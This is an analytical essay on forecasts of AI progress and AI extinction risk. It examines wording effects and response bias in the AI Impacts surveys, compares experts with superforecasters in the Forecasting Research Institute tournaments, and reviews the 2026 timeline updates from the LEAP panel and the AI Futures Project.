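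An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The milestone for occupations should therefore arrive no later than the one for tasks, but respondents put it decades later in all four rounds. The table's first three rows come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the last comes from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

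| Round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2023 respondents expected to wait 24 years for the first milestone and 93 for the second, which is 3.9 times as long. In 2024 they expected to wait 18 and 74 years, or 4.1 times as long, so the smaller gap in 2024 doesn't mean that they had become more consistent.

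AI Impacts gave the two versions to different random subsets of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the version about tasks and 774 the version about occupations. The 69-year gap between their answers doesn't mean that any respondent contradicted themselves, but two random samples of the same population shouldn't differ that much about the same event.

### What could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the gap exists. One possible explanation is unpacking. Respondents who were asked about occupations first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The milestone requires all occupations to be automatable, so each difficult example is a reason to expect a later date. People who only read "every task" may never have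 thought of a difficult example.

Another possibility is that respondents understood the two descriptions differently. "Task" may suggest something short and well defined, like an exam question, while "occupation" may suggest years of responsibility for patients or customers. If so, respondents could sincerely expect machines to be able to do every task long before they could do every job. The official definitions don't support this distinction, but respondents may not have read them closely.

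Another difference is that only respondents who got the version about tasks were told to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major disruption. A pandemic or world war could delay the milestone, so the version without that assumption should get later dates. But the effect would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole gap. In 2023 respondents gave the tasks milestone a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 30% by 2037, but respondents gave the occupations milestone only a 10% chance by then. For the assumption to explain that difference, they would have to put the chance of avoiding a major disruption to science by 2037 at 10/30 or less, which means at least a two-thirds chance of disruption.

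The way AI Impacts combines answers can make a modest disagreement look like a large one. It fits a curve of probability over time to each person's answers, then averages the curves. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. In an invented example, most respondents see a 50% chance by 2040, 70% by 2060 and 90% by 2100, and the rest see no chance before 2150. If one respondent in ten is a sceptic, the others have to reach 56% before the average reaches 50%, which happens in about 2046. If four in ten are sceptics, the others have to reach 83%, which happens in about 2087. The published date moves by 41 years when three respondents in ten change their minds. The wording about occupations might similarly have made a minority of respondents very sceptical and hardly affected the others.

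In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it, and assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for tasks than to the 93 for occupations. But each projection covered only one area, and AI can't do every task until the slowest area reaches human-level performance.

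Unpacking and a difference in meaning probably both contribute, but the surveys don't separate their effects, because the word "occupation" and the list of occupations always appeared together. Researchers could separate them by putting the list before half of the questions about tasks and removing it from half of the questions about occupations. Unpacking would be the better explanation if the list changed the dates for both tasks and occupations, whereas occupation dates that stayed late without the list would point to the difference in meaning.

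Until someone does that, it matters which date people quote, and they usually quote the one for tasks. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), the first summary of that year's round, AI Impacts gave only the date for tasks and acknowledged that leaving out the answers about occupations biased the result. A journalist who quoted only the date for occupations could report the same survey as evidence that human-level AI was more than a century away.

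### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the wording of its questions without changing the definition of the milestone. It asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how likely the milestone was to be reached within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person answered in the same format throughout.

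In the 2023 survey, people who were asked for years gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2040. Among people who were asked for probabilities, the 50% date was 2057. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

This is clearer evidence of a wording effect than the gap between tasks and occupations, because both groups read the same definition. One possible cause is reluctance to give high probabilities, which also lowers estimates in long chains of steps. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance within 10 years, 35% within 20 and 60% within 50, and hesitates to go above 60% for something so uncertain. A straight line between the last two answers reaches 50% at 38 years. If the same person had been asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, this reluctance would not have pushed the answer later in the same way.

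The 2047 date in the table combines answers from both formats, so it depends partly on AI Impacts' decision to give each format to half of the sample. The answers in the two formats differed by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. But AI Impacts used both formats in both rounds, so the format can't explain the change over time. Even the later of the two 2023 dates came before the combined forecast from 2022.

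Wording doesn't always matter this much. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about human extinction or a similarly bad outcome in four ways. The median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other, according to its methods *FAQ*. One question was about future AI advances causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 47% of respondents gave this at least a 10% chance. Another was about the same outcome happening because people couldn't control advanced AI. This is a narrower event, so it should be less likely, but 51% gave it at least a 10% chance. That resembles the Istanbul forecasters' error about Poland, although with samples of 1,321 and 661 people, the four-point difference could be chance.

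### Who agreed to answer

Random assignment lets researchers compare two wordings, but it doesn't make the respondents typical of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 21% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2016 replied. For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, or about 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake.

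Suppose half of the researchers expect human-level AI soon and half don't. If 13% of the first group and 7% of the second reply, the response rate is 10%, but 65% of the respondents expect it soon. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates in 2023. This is reassuring about the characteristics they could check, but they couldn't check the views on AI of people who didn't reply.

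The direction of any bias is also unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. But the 2024 survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Those people might expect faster progress than academics do.

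*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an extremely self-selected group, the audience at a Harvard event about the dangers of AI. The organisers adapted one of AI Impacts' questions about extinction and severe loss of human power, adding the word "unimpeded". Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the range from 40% to 60%, while AI researchers had given a median of 5% in 2023. Besides having chosen to attend, the audience differed from the researchers in expertise, answered the reworded question more than two years later, and chose from ranges instead of writing a number. It is therefore impossible to say how much each difference contributed to the gap.

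### Experts and superforecasters argue about extinction

The same difficulty affects the best-known comparison of experts with superforecasters, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that this study of long-term risks to humanity ran from June to October 2022. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast alone at first and later discussed the questions in teams. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for writing arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so they had a reason to share their best evidence.

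The groups still ended far apart on whether AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues give these medians:

| Group | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

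The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. There were few AI experts, so their interval is wide and slightly overlaps the superforecasters'. But the other two expert groups also gave much higher forecasts than the superforecasters. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap. The superforecasters who later reviewed Carlsmith's premises were also less worried than he was.

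The tournament can't show that a choice of reference class made the superforecasters and AI experts disagree, because the institute didn't assign reference classes to anyone. The disagreement may partly reflect the difference between the outside and inside views. Superforecasters often start from base rates, and there is no precedent for a species being wiped out by machines it built, while AI experts know more about how the systems work. But the groups also differed in knowledge, in forecasting experience and in their reasons for taking part. Someone who already thinks that extinction is a serious possibility is more likely to become an expert on existential risk.

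A companion test with members of the public gives better evidence of how comparisons affect estimates. The institute asked some people for the chance of human extinction without any comparisons. Others saw examples of familiar events with very low probabilities, and their estimates were lower by several orders of magnitude. One reason may be that people find it hard to express small chances as percentages. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may answer 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero, without noticing that many accidents they never worry about are far less likely than that.

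The lower estimates aren't necessarily better. Examples such as a lightning strike can help people use very small numbers, but they also suggest that extinction belongs in the same class. We have records of how often lightning kills people, but none for extinction from AI. Examples of disasters that experts had wrongly dismissed might have pushed the estimates up. The test does show that many people's answers to such a question are too unstable to be evidence of how likely extinction is.

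*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's later attempt to find the source of the disagreement, using a smaller group of 22 people with strongly opposed views of the danger. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. These figures are further apart than the tournament's partly because the organisers recruited people who disagreed, and partly because an existential catastrophe can include more than extinction. The participants worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

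### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Four of the tournament's resolved questions were about AI benchmarks. Three concerned tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects), and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). The fourth was about when AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. This table shows the probabilities that participants gave to the actual outcomes, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

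| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. But all four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to be wrong on all four questions, so together they provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than four.

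The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, where progress was slower than both groups expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. As with AI, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. Part of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from a general expectation of rapid progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI.

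Individual forecasters from both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The institute points out that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. The median of all the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate but still didn't beat the trend rule.

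The results provide little evidence about who is right on extinction, because the institute found almost no correlation across participants between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answer will depend on Bostrom's standard for AGI as well as on the technology.

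### Where the forecasts stand

More recent forecasts differ in what they count as success and in what they assume. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from April and May 2026. In November 2026, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published its latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues.

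| Forecasters | Milestone | Assumption | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents, late 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | In earlier rounds, no major disruption to science | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts' respondents, late 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | No such assumption in earlier rounds | 50% by 2098 |
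| The institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI: AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | The same | Median of 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
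| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | Presumably the same | 35–65% before 2028 |

People quoting these dates can easily leave out the assumptions behind them. The institute's experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Their median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Someone who held both median views would therefore give AGI only a 40% chance (0.8 × 50%) by 2050. Their overall chance would reach 50% later, when the conditional chance reached 62.5%.

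The Forecasting Research Institute has also had to clarify what one of its numbers means. It had asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, and reported the average answer, 23%, as if it were the scenario's probability. It changed the wording after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected. Panellists with very different beliefs could all answer 23%. They might all be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", in which case none of them thinks a majority could choose it. Or they might all see a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will.

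Superforecasters aren't always more cautious than experts. The panel estimated when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts and superforecasters were different people from those in the 2022 tournament and had seen four more years of progress, so the change doesn't show whether any individual changed their mind.

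The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed quickly during 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. Until the November update, Kokotajlo gave the AI researcher in the table a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

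That milestone is narrower than the institute's definition of AGI, because an AI could replace AI researchers and still be a poor lawyer. A forecaster could therefore expect the milestone in 2027 and AGI much later. The last milestone in the table is at least as demanding as the institute's AGI, but the AI Futures Project gives it about as high a chance before 2028 as the institute's medians imply for AGI by 2050. The definitions can't explain that difference, though the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down may explain some of it. The rest probably reflects a real disagreement, along with new evidence that the institute's panel hadn't seen.

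The main new evidence was an estimate by METR that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They then extended several trends, including employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Most of the resulting dates for the AI researcher fell in 2027, and the latest was mid-2028.

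Because these methods share evidence, their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent methods would be. If METR's estimate is too high, or employees exaggerate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be too early. The group also acknowledged that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, although it thought they were very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions.

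The earliest date, February 2027, came from the group's existing model, using only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. The group treated this as a sign that the model might be wrong and looked for reasons. Suppose a reader had been 80% confident in the model, and thought that if it was wrong, the chance of such a speed-up was 30%. Her confidence in the model should now be

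0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 35%

She would then have good reason to take the speed-up seriously but to give the model's February 2027 date much less weight than she would have given its forecasts before.
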